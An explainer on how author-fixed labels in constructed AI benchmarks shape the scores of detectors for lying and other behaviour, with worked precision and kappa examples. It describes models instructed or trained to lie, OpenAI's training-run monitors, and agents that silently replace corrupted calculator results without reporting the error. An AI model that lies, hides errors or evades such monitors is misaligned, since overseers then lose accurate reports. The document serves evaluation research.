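# Author-fixed labels in constructed AI benchmarks and what detector scores measured against them mean

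## Detectors, constructed test items and the labels they are scored against

In AI safety research, a detector is any method that marks an AI system's output, or the transcript of a whole session, as showing or not showing a given behaviour, such as lying, sabotage, cheating on a test or failing to re-check a calculation. Before anyone relies on a detector, researchers need to measure how often it is right, which requires cases where the answer is already known. Ordinary use supplies few such cases, so researchers construct them. They write a scenario, or a prompt that instructs a model to lie, and attach a label such as "deceptive" or "honest" to the resulting transcript. In many benchmarks (fixed collections of test items with a scoring rule), the person who built each item also set its label, and nobody else checked it. Researchers disagree about how far to trust scores measured against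 such author-fixed labels.

### Kinds of detector

Detectors differ in what they work on. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four lie detectors for language models. One is a judge, a second language model that reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and gives a verdict. Another asks the model yes-or-no follow-up questions and feeds the probabilities of its answers into a small statistical classifier. The other two are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). One probe, Did-You-Lie, works on transcripts to which the tester has added a question about whether the model was lying.

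A detector can also be a simple rule. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) studied agents (language models that act through tools) as they solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator. Their verification rule marks a run as re-checked if the agent sends the calculator an expression it sent at an earlier step.

### How a detector gets its score

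In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 constructed transcripts, the author labelled 100 deceptive and 100 honest. A detector flags 90 of the transcripts labelled deceptive and 10 of those labelled honest.

| | Labelled deceptive | Labelled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive. The detector flagged 100 transcripts, and 90 of them are labelled "deceptive", so precision is 90/100 = 0.90. Recall is the share of truly positive items that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Precision and recall match only because of the numbers in this example. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative items that the detector flags, here 10 of 100, or 0.10.

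Most detectors produce a number, and somebody has to choose a threshold to turn it into a flag. With a stricter threshold, the same detector might flag 60 deceptive transcripts and 2 honest ones. Precision would rise to 60/62, about 0.97, the false positive rate would fall to 0.02, and recall would drop to 0.60. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed lie is compared with a false alarm. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate in advance and report the recall at that point, which makes the result sensitive to how they set the threshold. In the invented benchmark, a false positive rate of 1% means one flagged honest transcript. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive items at that rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that calibrated the threshold, and got 73.2%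 after correcting it.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of negative items that the detector leaves unflagged. Here it is (0.90 + 0.90)/2 = 0.90. It is more informative than plain accuracy when the test set is lopsided. If 190 of the 200 transcripts were honest, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the level of chance. When Cooney and colleagues moved from models instructed to lie to models they had trained to lie, the two detectors from earlier work scored 0.52 and 0.50, about chance. Precision, unlike recall and balanced accuracy, depends on prevalence, the share of truly positive cases in the set, which a benchmark's author can choose freely.

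The definitions all refer to items that are *truly* positive or negative, but the arithmetic used the author's labels. The difference matters only if some labels are wrong, in which case the 0.90 measures how often the detector agrees with the author.

### What rests on such scores

Developers have begun to base decisions on detectors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration for now. The company's recommended safeguards include live monitoring with high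 recall and an alert system that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Establishing that a monitor has high recall requires a set of cases with trusted labels.

False positives matter too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described OpenAI's monitoring as of August. Classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. When an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm that they cannot clear in that time therefore stops legitimate work, while a missed breach lets the activity continue.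 OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. In such a review, a recall of 0.90 would be part of the argument for going ahead.

### Where the labels come from

Authors often fix an item's label when they make the item. To build their Varied Deception test set, Cooney and colleagues ran each trivia question twice, once under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encourages honesty and once under one that induces lying. The type of prompt determines the label. They used 64 prompts of each type and ended with about 5,000 samples. As a safeguard, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took this as evidence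 that it believed the correct answer.

Making items by hand is common well beyond lie detection. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 43.3% included items handcrafted by their authors, more than used any other source. That figure concerns the items rather than their labels, and it covers benchmarks of model ability as well as safety.

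A program can also supply labels. In the arithmetic study, Adeniji and colleagues corrupted each calculator result with a probability of 0.15, for example by shifting a whole number by one or two or swapping two neighbouring digits. The program recorded both the correct result and the one the calculator returned, so labelling a result as wrong required no judgement. The researchers then replayed every recorded tool call in 10,881 runs, and all of them reproduced. This is about as secure as a label can be, but it covers only what the tool did, not how the agent interpreted it.

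Adeniji and colleagues used later events to label how the model handled each corrupted result. A second program searched the next 30 steps for the wrong value and the right one. It recorded the error as used if the wrong value reached the final answer or appeared without the right one, and as replaced if the right value appeared instead. If neither value reappeared, the case got no label, which happened in 12 of 17 cases for one of the smaller models in the pilot study.

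Finally, people who did not make the items can label them. Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers classify the benchmarks in their survey, with a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a form of kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when reviewers agree completely. The reviewers were answering categorical questions about published papers, which is arguably easier than deciding whether a chatbot meant to mislead.

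### What a label can state

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to give wrong answers, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "Sydney". The label "deceptive" on this transcript could stand for any of three claims:

- The author told the model to lie. This is a claim about how the item was made, and the prompt settles it.
- The answer is false. This is a claim about what the output shows, and an atlas settles it.
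- The model believed otherwise. This is a claim about what lay behind the output, and no document settles it.

Lie detectors are mainly meant to detect what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, so a wrong answer that the model believes is not a lie. To label a belief, a tester has to infer it from indirect evidence, such as the model's answer to the same question under a neutral prompt or its chain of thought.

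The three claims are often all true, but one can be true while another is false. The model might disregard the prompt and answer "Canberra", which is true even though the author told it to lie. It might also disregard the prompt and answer "Sydney" because it believes Sydney is the capital. The author told it to lie and its answer is false, but it has reported what it believes. Varied Deception removes most cases of plain ignorance like this one by filtering out questions that a model cannot answer under neutral conditions.

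The filter does not help when the prompt itself changes what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adapted an existing test in which they gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different AI model. This seemed to produce lies on demand, because Gemini would then say it was Qwen. An author who labelled by construction would mark the transcript deceptive, and a check of the output would confirm that the statement is false. But Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim under normal questioning, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its own identity. If so, the transcript would be labelled deceptive even though Gemini believed what it said.

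Another possible explanation is that Gemini simply obeys its system prompt. Smith and colleagues tried to test this by making the pretence explicit, with wording such as "Pretend you are Qwen", and by assigning the model far less plausible identities. Neither had the same effect, which counts against this explanation. The evidence is still behavioural, however, and a model keeping up a lie would also be expected to persist under questioning, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. The belief label for the Gemini transcript is therefore only a reasonable inference. Cooney and colleagues similarly accept that some of the lie-inducing prompts in their own test set, Varied Deception, may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, particularly when the prompts involve role-play. For this reason, they use the test set mainly to compare detectors with one another.

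What counts as a mistake depends on the claim being made. If Smith and colleagues are right about the Gemini transcript, a probe that tracked belief perfectly would not flag it, and this would be scored as a miss on a benchmark that labels by construction. The ten unflagged "deceptive" transcripts in the invented benchmark could be ten failures of the detector or ten items in which the model was not lying, and the table would be the same in both cases.

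### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is whether repeated or independent labelling gives the same result, and validity is whether a label or score measures what its users say it measures. For benchmarks, Bean and colleagues use the narrower term construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. By their count, 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered some evidence of it.

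A label can be perfectly reliable and still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. The rule that Adeniji and colleagues used to detect verification always gives the same answer for the same record. Yet in many runs the calculator returned a corrupted value and the agent carried on with a different, often correct one, without calling the tool again or mentioning the error. The rule accurately labels these runs "not verified", but a reader who takes that to mean "did not notice" draws the wrong conclusion. Depending on the model, these unmentioned replacements made up between 10% and 85% of the corrupted results whose outcome the researchers could determine. The rule also makes the opposite error, counting an agent stuck in a loop as checking its work because it repeats its calls.

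Conversely, a measure can target the right thing but give inconsistent results. Comparing an agent's final number with the known solution is a sensible way to check whether it solved the problem, but when Adeniji and colleagues reran one model on identical questions with its randomness setting at zero, the verdict changed on 8% of them. Annotators may also disagree with one another even when they are asked exactly the right question, "did the model intend to mislead?" Averaging over many runs or annotators can reduce this inconsistency, but it does not correct a rule that is consistently wrong.

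One person assigns each author-fixed label once, so there is no second set of labels to compare with the first, and their reliability is unknown. This matters little when the label records that the author told the model to lie, since the author wrote the instruction. It matters more when the label records that the model believed something other than what it said, because that is a judgement the author is no better placed to make than another reader.

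## The case that the author's label is true by construction

Someone who causes a fact usually knows it better than someone who has to work it out afterwards. A researcher who writes the instruction to lie, or who changes a calculator's answer from 6 to 5, knows that it happened. An annotator who later reads the transcript can at best recover what the researcher already knows. Chemists use the same reasoning when they test an assay by adding a known dose of a drug to a blood sample and comparing the instrument's reading with that dose. A panel's guesses about the dose would add nothing. On this view, independent annotators cost money and can only introduce errors into a label that was already correct.

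The view is also consistent with annotators being good at their job. On clear cases, they tend to confirm the author's label. In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had five people check each of their hand-written hateful and harmless texts, and at least four of the five agreed with the author's label for 99.4% of the texts.

### Rare behaviour and matched pairs

Construction also supplies cases that are rare in ordinary data. If one transcript in 10,000 from ordinary use were deceptive, a researcher would have to read about a million transcripts to find 100 deceptive ones, the number in the invented benchmark.

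*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument for testing language software in general. Its method, CheckList, borrows the software engineering practice of giving a program inputs whose correct outputs the tester already knows. For example, a tester may want to know whether a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, can handle negation. The tester writes a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, then fills the slots from word lists to get sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Every sentence is negative because the template negates a positive verb.

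Commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time on sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Ordinary test data can hide this weakness. Two research models scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the sentences containing negation in a standard set of film reviews, yet failed simple negation tests. Presumably the reviews offered other clues to the writer's opinion that the short constructed sentences lacked.

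Templates let people write many test cases quickly. In a two-hour trial with 18 practitioners, the group that had templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests with 198 cases each, while the group without guidance wrote 5.8 tests with about seven cases each. But if a template's label is wrong, every sentence made from it is mislabelled. Ribeiro and colleagues' printed examples include "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." with "negative" as the expected answer. This is probably a misprint, since one of the research models failed only 3% of that test, which would be hard to do if the test's positive sentences were mislabelled. But CheckList has no step for catching such an error in the test itself, and Ribeiro and colleagues list labelling errors among the problems it cannot directly address.

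Two of CheckList's test types don't need a label for the original text. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline, and the classifier fails if its prediction changes. A directional test adds something with a known effect, such as "You are lame.", and the classifier fails if it then rates the text as more positive. The author only has to know what the edit does, so the claim that authors know the right answer because they constructed the test is most secure here.

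*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) builds contrast sets by altering existing test items as little as possible while changing the correct answer. A caption that correctly describes two dogs face to face becomes false if "dogs" becomes "cats" or "two" becomes "three". Everything else stays the same, so a model that relies on an incidental feature of the caption will give both versions the same answer and get one of them wrong. Such features are common. In one widely used dataset of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when one sentence follows from the other, and a model can exploit that without understanding either sentence.

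Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's own authors, not hired crowd workers, make the edits, because the authors best understand which phenomena the dataset should test and may find this hard to explain to non-experts. As a check, team members who had not made the edits answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each for four of the ten datasets. They scored 0.4 points lower on the edited film reviews than on the originals, and 6.8 points lower on the dataset with the largest drop. If many of the edited items had been mislabeled, the scores should have fallen further.

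Models did much worse. One that judged captions against images scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones. Gardner and colleagues also found that it was right on every item in a set, including the original, for 30.1% of sets.

The same count can be applied to the invented benchmark. Suppose its 200 transcripts form 100 pairs, each with a deceptive and an honest version of the same conversation, and the detector flags 90 of the deceptive versions and 10 of the honest ones. It might have flagged both versions in ten pairs and neither version in ten others, getting 80 pairs entirely right. Or it might have got ten pairs backwards and the other 90 right. Precision and recall are 0.90 either way, but in the first case the detector failed to tell the two versions apart in 20 pairs. Only a benchmark built in pairs can reveal this. Even a perfect score would not prove that the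 detector tracks deception. Gardner and colleagues caution that nobody can write every neighbouring case, so such sets can expose a fault but not rule one out.

### When the maker is the better witness

A writer's intent is harder for an outsider to check than whether a caption fits a picture, because the writer may know something that no reader can see. Sarcasm is a convenient test because writers can say afterwards whether they meant to be sarcastic.

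For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. Each user had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. Tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could post one just for the survey. For part of the collection, they also paid three other people to label each tweet and used the majority label. They chose annotators who shared a country and a gender, because earlier research had found that ideas of sarcasm vary with both.

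The writers had meant 87 of the tweets in this comparison sarcastically. The annotators' majority vote marked 61 of these as sarcastic, along with 50 tweets that were not meant that way. As a detector of the writers' intent, the majority vote had a recall of 61/87, or 0.70, and a precision of 61/111, or 0.55. The annotators did not agree well with one another either, with kappa between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair.

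Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party labels for sarcasm should not be trusted. Their evidence supports this for intended sarcasm, but the conclusion does not extend to every use of such labels. They note that a system for detecting hate speech also has to consider how audiences might take a post. If the question is how readers will take a tweet, the annotators are the better authority and the 50 extra tweets are not errors.

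The source of the labels can also change how well a detector seems to work. One type of model reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.874 on tweets an earlier project had collected by hashtag, but 0.364 on iSarcasm, where the writers labeled their own tweets. Some of that gap may come from iSarcasm's smaller share of sarcastic tweets, which makes a high F-score harder to reach. The later iSarcasmEval, one of the six test sets in *SarcasmBench* (2024), also uses the writers' own labels.

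But Oprea and Magdy did not accept every label that a writer offered. They applied a series of quality checks, and a trained linguist read each sarcastic tweet with its explanation and removed those whose explanation was unclear or did not justify the label. Checks by people other than the writers cut the sarcastic tweets from 1,236 to 777, rejecting more than a third of the labels even though writers are supposed to be the best judges of what they meant.

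The result is also hard to apply to AI benchmarks because the Twitter users were reporting their own intentions, whereas a benchmark author's label on a transcript concerns the model's intentions. An author who scripts the whole transcript by hand does know what the speaker in it means, as a novelist does, but then no model produced the lie, so there is no model belief for a detector to find.

### The dispute over linguists' own judgments

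A weaker form of the view is that a test item's author may not have caused the property that the label names, but knows the subject well enough for one opinion to be sufficient. Linguists have argued for decades about whether one expert's opinion is sufficient, because much of the theory of syntax depends on such judgments. Syntacticians support their claims with pairs of sentences, one that sounds acceptable to native speakers and one that does not, such as "The men are leaving" and "The men is leaving". According to Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, most published judgments are those of one person, the article's author, occasionally with feedback from colleagues.

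Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko were among the prominent critics of informal acceptability judgments. The objection is that the linguist whose theory depends on a sentence being unacceptable also declares it unacceptable. But it is hard to tell from a few bad examples how often this goes wrong. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, point out that Gibson and Fedorenko's 2013 criticism tested seven data points covering three phenomena, and that earlier critics had not claimed to choose their examples at random.

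Sprouse and colleagues randomly sampled 150 sentences that authors had marked as unacceptable or doubtful in ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal, and matched each with an acceptable counterpart. They prepared eight versions of each pair and recruited 936 people without linguistic training. One group rated sentences on a seven-point scale, another rated them against a reference sentence, and a third chose the better sentence of each pair. They analysed each group's answers in five ways. Their preferred estimate is that participants agreed with the published judgment 95% of the time, with a margin of error of just over five points. Across all the tasks and analyses, the figure ranged from 85% to 99%.

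This is strong evidence for one type of single-expert label. The study covered simple judgments of whether an American English sentence sounds acceptable, which made up about 48% of the English data in the journal. It left out judgments about what a sentence can mean or whether two phrases refer to the same person, partly because participants would have needed special instruction. Deciding whether a model meant to mislead is arguably closer to those omitted judgments than to the ones Sprouse and colleagues tested.

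Linzen and Oseki raise a different objection. A random sample of published contrasts mixes the subtle ones that critics worry about with many that are so obvious no competent author could get them wrong. They also suspected that English benefits from its large community of linguists, who catch doubtful examples before or during review. So they picked 14 published contrasts in Hebrew and 14 in Japanese that they, as native speakers, found questionable, and added four uncontroversial ones in each language as controls. 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers rated the sentences. Half of the questionable Hebrew contrasts and a third of the questionable Japanese ones failed to replicate.

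Linzen and Oseki chose the contrasts because they looked wrong, so these figures are not error rates for Hebrew or Japanese linguistics. One article that supplied three of the doubtful Hebrew contrasts contains more than a hundred Hebrew examples. The comparison also doesn't establish that English judgments are better, because the English sample was not selected in the same way. The experiment does establish that one informed reader can find bad labels at a high rate just by looking for them. Linzen and Oseki therefore recommend a simple system of open review, with formal experiments only for controversial cases.

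One expert's benchmark labels are likely to be correct in clear cases but much less likely to be correct in subtle ones. A single overall agreement rate will hide this difference if most of the items are clear.

### Where the guarantee ends

The calculator study by Adeniji and colleagues is close to an ideal case of labels that are true by construction. The program's record, confirmed on replay, establishes which results were wrong, but the agent's reply is harder to label.

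The most common problem is the unmentioned replacement of a corrupted value, which Adeniji and colleagues call a silent override. One run from their pilot went as follows:

1. The agent asked the calculator for 2 × 3.
2. The program returned 5 and recorded that the true value was 6.
3. In its next step, the agent carried on with 6. It did not repeat the calculation or mention a discrepancy.
4. The agent finished the problem and gave the correct final answer.

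Three automatic rules then labelled the run "correct" because the final answer matched the known solution, "recovered" because the false value did not spread, and "not verified" because the agent never sent the same expression to the calculator again. These labels do not show whether the agent checked the calculator. It may have worked out 2 × 3 itself, noticed the error and said nothing, or it may have written 6 without taking in the calculator's answer. Some models' reasoning is also hidden from researchers, so an agent may have remarked on the error where they could not read it.

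To see how well the rules matched a human reading, one member of the team reviewed 90 of the 180 pilot runs. On whether the final answer was correct, the reviewer and the rule agreed every time. On verification, they agreed in 67 of 81 comparable runs, or 83%. The reported counts imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: verified | 4 | 12 | 16 |
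| Rule: not verified | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

The rule and the reviewer agreed on 83% of the 81 runs, but a rule that always answered "not verified" would have matched the reviewer on 75 of them, or 93%. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller says yes, from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible gain over chance. Chance agreement here is (16/81 × 6/81) + (65/81 × 75/81), or about 0.76, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or about 0.29. The reviewer accepted four of the 16 runs that the rule counted as verified.

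The reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed all of them in one step in 67 of the 90 runs, which favours agreement. The reviewer also chose the runs, partly by following the detectors' flags, and so probably included a disproportionate number of difficult ones, which would lower agreement.

Adeniji and colleagues then brought in two annotators who saw neither the automatic labels nor the first reviewer's. On 40 runs drawn at random, both annotators agreed with the rule about every final answer. On verification, one annotator's kappa with the rule was 0.28 and the other's was −0.18, worse than chance. Their kappa with each other was only 0.29. The verification label therefore still lacked support when the annotators were blind to the labels and the runs were random, and the annotators agreed too little with each other to supply a clear standard to replace it.

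The same annotators judged 60 individual corruptions to test a rule that flags likely silent overrides. The rule had flagged 1,020 corruptions and left 2,148 unflagged. Adeniji and colleagues drew 30 from each group, shuffled them and hid the flags. The flagged sample gives an estimate of precision. The unflagged sample is also needed for recall, because it gives an estimate of how many silent overrides the rule missed.

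One annotator accepted 20 of the 23 flagged events that they could judge, for a precision of 87%. Applied to all 1,020 flagged events, that rate gives about 887 real overrides. The same annotator found 10 overrides among the 24 unflagged events that they could judge, which scales up to about 895 in the larger unflagged group. Recall is therefore 887/(887 + 895), or 50%. The other annotator's labels gave a precision of 75% and a recall of 71%.

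Much of the disagreement between the annotators was over what counts as silent. In eight of the ten events that the first annotator counted as missed, the agent had repeated the identical calculation, which the rule's definition excludes. The second annotator labelled all eight as not silent. Removing those eight from the misses raises the first annotator's estimate of recall from 50% to 83%, with no change to any of the runs.

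The annotators agreed in 32 of 35 events when they only had to identify which value the agent carried forward. When they had to judge from the same records whether the event was a silent override, they agreed in 24 of 42, with a kappa of 0.17, because they interpreted the records differently.

The context of a run also affects what its label means. In a second task, agents answered chemistry questions using retrieved energies and the same calculator. None of the five models repeated a corrupted calculation, and they used the wrong result in 63% of the cases the researchers could determine, compared with 11% for the same models on arithmetic. The size of the errors differed between the tasks, so Adeniji and colleagues claim only the direction of the change, not its size. Even so, an agent labeled "not verified" on arithmetic had often quietly corrected the error, while one with that label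 on chemistry had more often accepted it.

Researchers who construct an item can therefore be certain of what they did to it, but not of how to interpret the model's response. Researchers who build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour, likewise know what training they gave but still have to interpret what the model does. In the invented benchmark, the author can keep the label certain by narrowing it to "told to lie". The detector's recall of 0.90 then means that it flags 90% of the conversations in which someone told the model to lie, but a developer whose model might lie without being told to also needs to know whether the detector would catch those lies.

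## The case for independent annotators

Most benchmark authors want the label "deceptive" to describe what the model did, not just that it was told to lie. Applying such a label requires someone to read the transcript and interpret it. Supporters of independent annotation argue that the author's judgment alone is then not enough, because a label that only its author can reproduce may reflect the author's own reading habits rather than the benchmark's published definition.

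The argument comes from content analysis, a branch of social science that sorts texts into categories and counts them, for example to find out how many newspaper articles on a subject are hostile. In Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*, the test of a category is whether other people, working separately with the same written instructions, assign the same labels. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), by Ron Artstein and Massimo Poesio, explains this requirement to language technology researchers and treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for valid labels. If annotators cannot agree, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the texts.

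Suppose the invented benchmark's author defined a transcript as deceptive if the model asserts something it believes to be false. Around the thirtieth transcript, the author also began to count evasive answers as deceptive, and relabelled the earlier transcripts to match. The labels are now consistent, and the author would assign the same ones again a month later. But a detector that follows the published definition will miss the evasive transcripts and lose recall, while a detector that happens to react to evasiveness will gain recall. A second annotator who had only the written definition would leave the evasive answers unmarked, and the author would learn that the labels no longer matched the definition.

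### How an agreement study works

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) illustrates the full procedure. It compares four automatic ways of scoring customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's records. Im needed human labels for 120 conversations to find out which scoring method was right. Each label answered one of three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with company policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

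The guideline was written before the labelling began and covered awkward cases, such as a customer who ends the conversation before the agent can act. The two annotators practised on one conversation from outside the sample. Im then froze the guideline so that nobody could adjust a rule to suit the conversations that followed.

Both annotators then labelled all 120 conversations without conferring. They could see the policy, the full conversation and the changes the agent had made, but not the benchmark's answer, the automatic evaluators' results or which model had produced the conversation.

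Im calculated agreement before the annotators discussed their answers. They had given the same answer about handling the request in 84.2% of the conversations, about changing the database in 75.0% and about policy in 65.0%. If they had talked first, the figures would have been close to 100% and would have measured how well they persuaded each other.

Im had also fixed in advance what would happen after a poor result. The annotators met once to discuss the policy question and decided that an agent complied if the final state of the records did, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. They then separately answered that question again for all 120 conversations and agreed on 74.2% of them. They held no further rounds. An author who keeps repeating this cycle can reach almost any target for agreement.

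In the last step, adjudication, the annotators settle their remaining disagreements to produce one label per item. In this study they settled 80 labels across 62 conversations and wrote a justification for each. They were allowed to leave a case unresolved but never did. Adjudication makes the labels usable but not more reproducible, since a different pair might have settled the same cases differently. Here it also produced a new rule that a request the customer has fully confirmed remains the agent's duty even if the customer then leaves. The annotators applied this rule to seven conversations, but nobody has tested whether outsiders would apply it the same way.

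The study falls short of Krippendorff's standard in one respect. One annotator was Im, and the other was a product manager at the same company who had taken no part in designing the experiments. Im lists the shared employer as a weakness and points out that 65% agreement in the first round is consistent with independent judgement. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the colleague followed Im's lead, but it does less to address the worry that two people from one company bring the same assumptions to the conversations they agree on.

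### Correcting for chance

Written as a formula, Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure from the calculator study, is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 of the transcripts from the invented benchmark:

| | B: deceptive | B: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deceptive | 40 | 15 | 55 |
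| A: honest | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of 100 transcripts, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.80. Annotator A answers "deceptive" 55% of the time and annotator B 45%, so chance agreement is (0.55 × 0.45) + (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.495. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.495)/(1 − 0.495), or about 0.60.

Now suppose they label 100 transcripts from a source in which deception is rare:

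| | B: deceptive | B: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deceptive | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| A: honest | 6 | 85 | 91 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Raw agreement has gone up to 0.88, but chance agreement is (0.09 × 0.09) + (0.91 × 0.91), or about 0.836, so kappa is only (0.88 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.27.

Kappa falls because nearly all the agreement concerns honest transcripts. Two annotators who each label 91 of 100 transcripts honest would agree on about 84 by chance, and these two agreed on 88. Of the 15 transcripts that at least one annotator marked as deceptive, both marked only three, compared with 40 of 60 in the first table. This matters when scoring a detector because recall depends entirely on the items labelled positive.

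Im's results show what statisticians call the prevalence paradox, a drop in kappa on lopsided data. When the annotators answered the policy question a second time, raw agreement rose from 0.650 to 0.742, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators answered "compliant" more often the second time, and the reported figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 0.49 to about 0.63. Im had planned for this by also reporting Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

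The choice of coefficient can therefore greatly change how strong the agreement looks. AC1 is about 0.60 for the first invented table, the same as kappa, but about 0.86 for the second, where kappa is 0.27. Both coefficients are valid, but they make different assumptions about how often annotators would agree by guessing. The four counts are more useful to a reader because they show that the annotators shared only three positives in the second table.

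Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha comes to about 0.60 and 0.27 for the two tables, so the prevalence paradox affects it too. But it can be used in more kinds of study. Cohen's kappa requires exactly two annotators who label every item. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two but requires the same number of labels on each item. Alpha can be calculated for any number of annotators, even when some labels are missing, and it can count a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal. Krippendorff's thresholds are 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Both tables fall below 0.667, although the thresholds are conventions that no theorem supports.

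*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds existing test items for a use that someone describes in plain words. Ten practitioners judged whether the items it found were relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, with three judgements on each item. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 across five groups of queries, which looks very low. But the lowest value came from a group of broad topics such as law, where the average rating was 0.96 out of 1. The annotators found almost everything relevant, which left little room for their agreement to exceed chance. Most of their disagreements were also between "relevant" and "partially relevant", which Fleiss' kappa penalises as heavily as those between "relevant" and "irrelevant". A statistic that accounts for the order of the ratings would have been useful here. Neither explanation does much to account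 for the low agreement in another group, where the average rating was 0.58 and kappa still reached only 0.29.

### Agreement with the author and agreement among the others

An agreement study of author-fixed labels can measure whether annotators agree with the author and with one another. Many published figures cover only one kind of agreement, but an author needs both to find out what has gone wrong.

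Suppose five annotators read a transcript labeled "deceptive" in the invented benchmark, and all five call it honest. The author probably made a mistake, such as attaching the label to the wrong version of a pair, but may instead have known something about the item that the annotators were not shown. Asking the author to recheck the item will usually settle which it was.

If the annotators agree on most transcripts but disagree whenever the model is playing a role, the guideline has a different fault. It doesn't cover role-play, so each annotator has filled the gap in their own way. An extra rule should bring them into agreement. Much of the disagreement over "silent" overrides in the calculator study came from a gap like this. Im's new rule about corrected mistakes also helped, but a quarter of the conversations were still in dispute, so the gap in the guideline was only part of the problem.

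Sometimes the annotators disagree about one transcript but agree about others of its type. For example, a model that has seen two conflicting dates for a meeting and mentions only one may be misleading the user or just careless, and the transcript may not contain enough detail to tell which. The author can add the missing detail or drop the item, unless the disagreement is a legitimate difference of opinion that no rewriting would remove.

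*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured only agreement with the benchmark's own labels. The benchmark consists of 1,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's session), which language models generated in simulation. The generator begins with a chosen risk, so the label exists before the trajectory does. About half the trajectories are unsafe, and each of these has three further labels: where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong (the "failure mode") and what harm resulted.

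Five reviewers from the author team first audited the whole benchmark, with two reading each trajectory. They changed five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels and 165 of the more detailed labels. About a quarter of the unsafe trajectories needed at least one correction to a detailed label.

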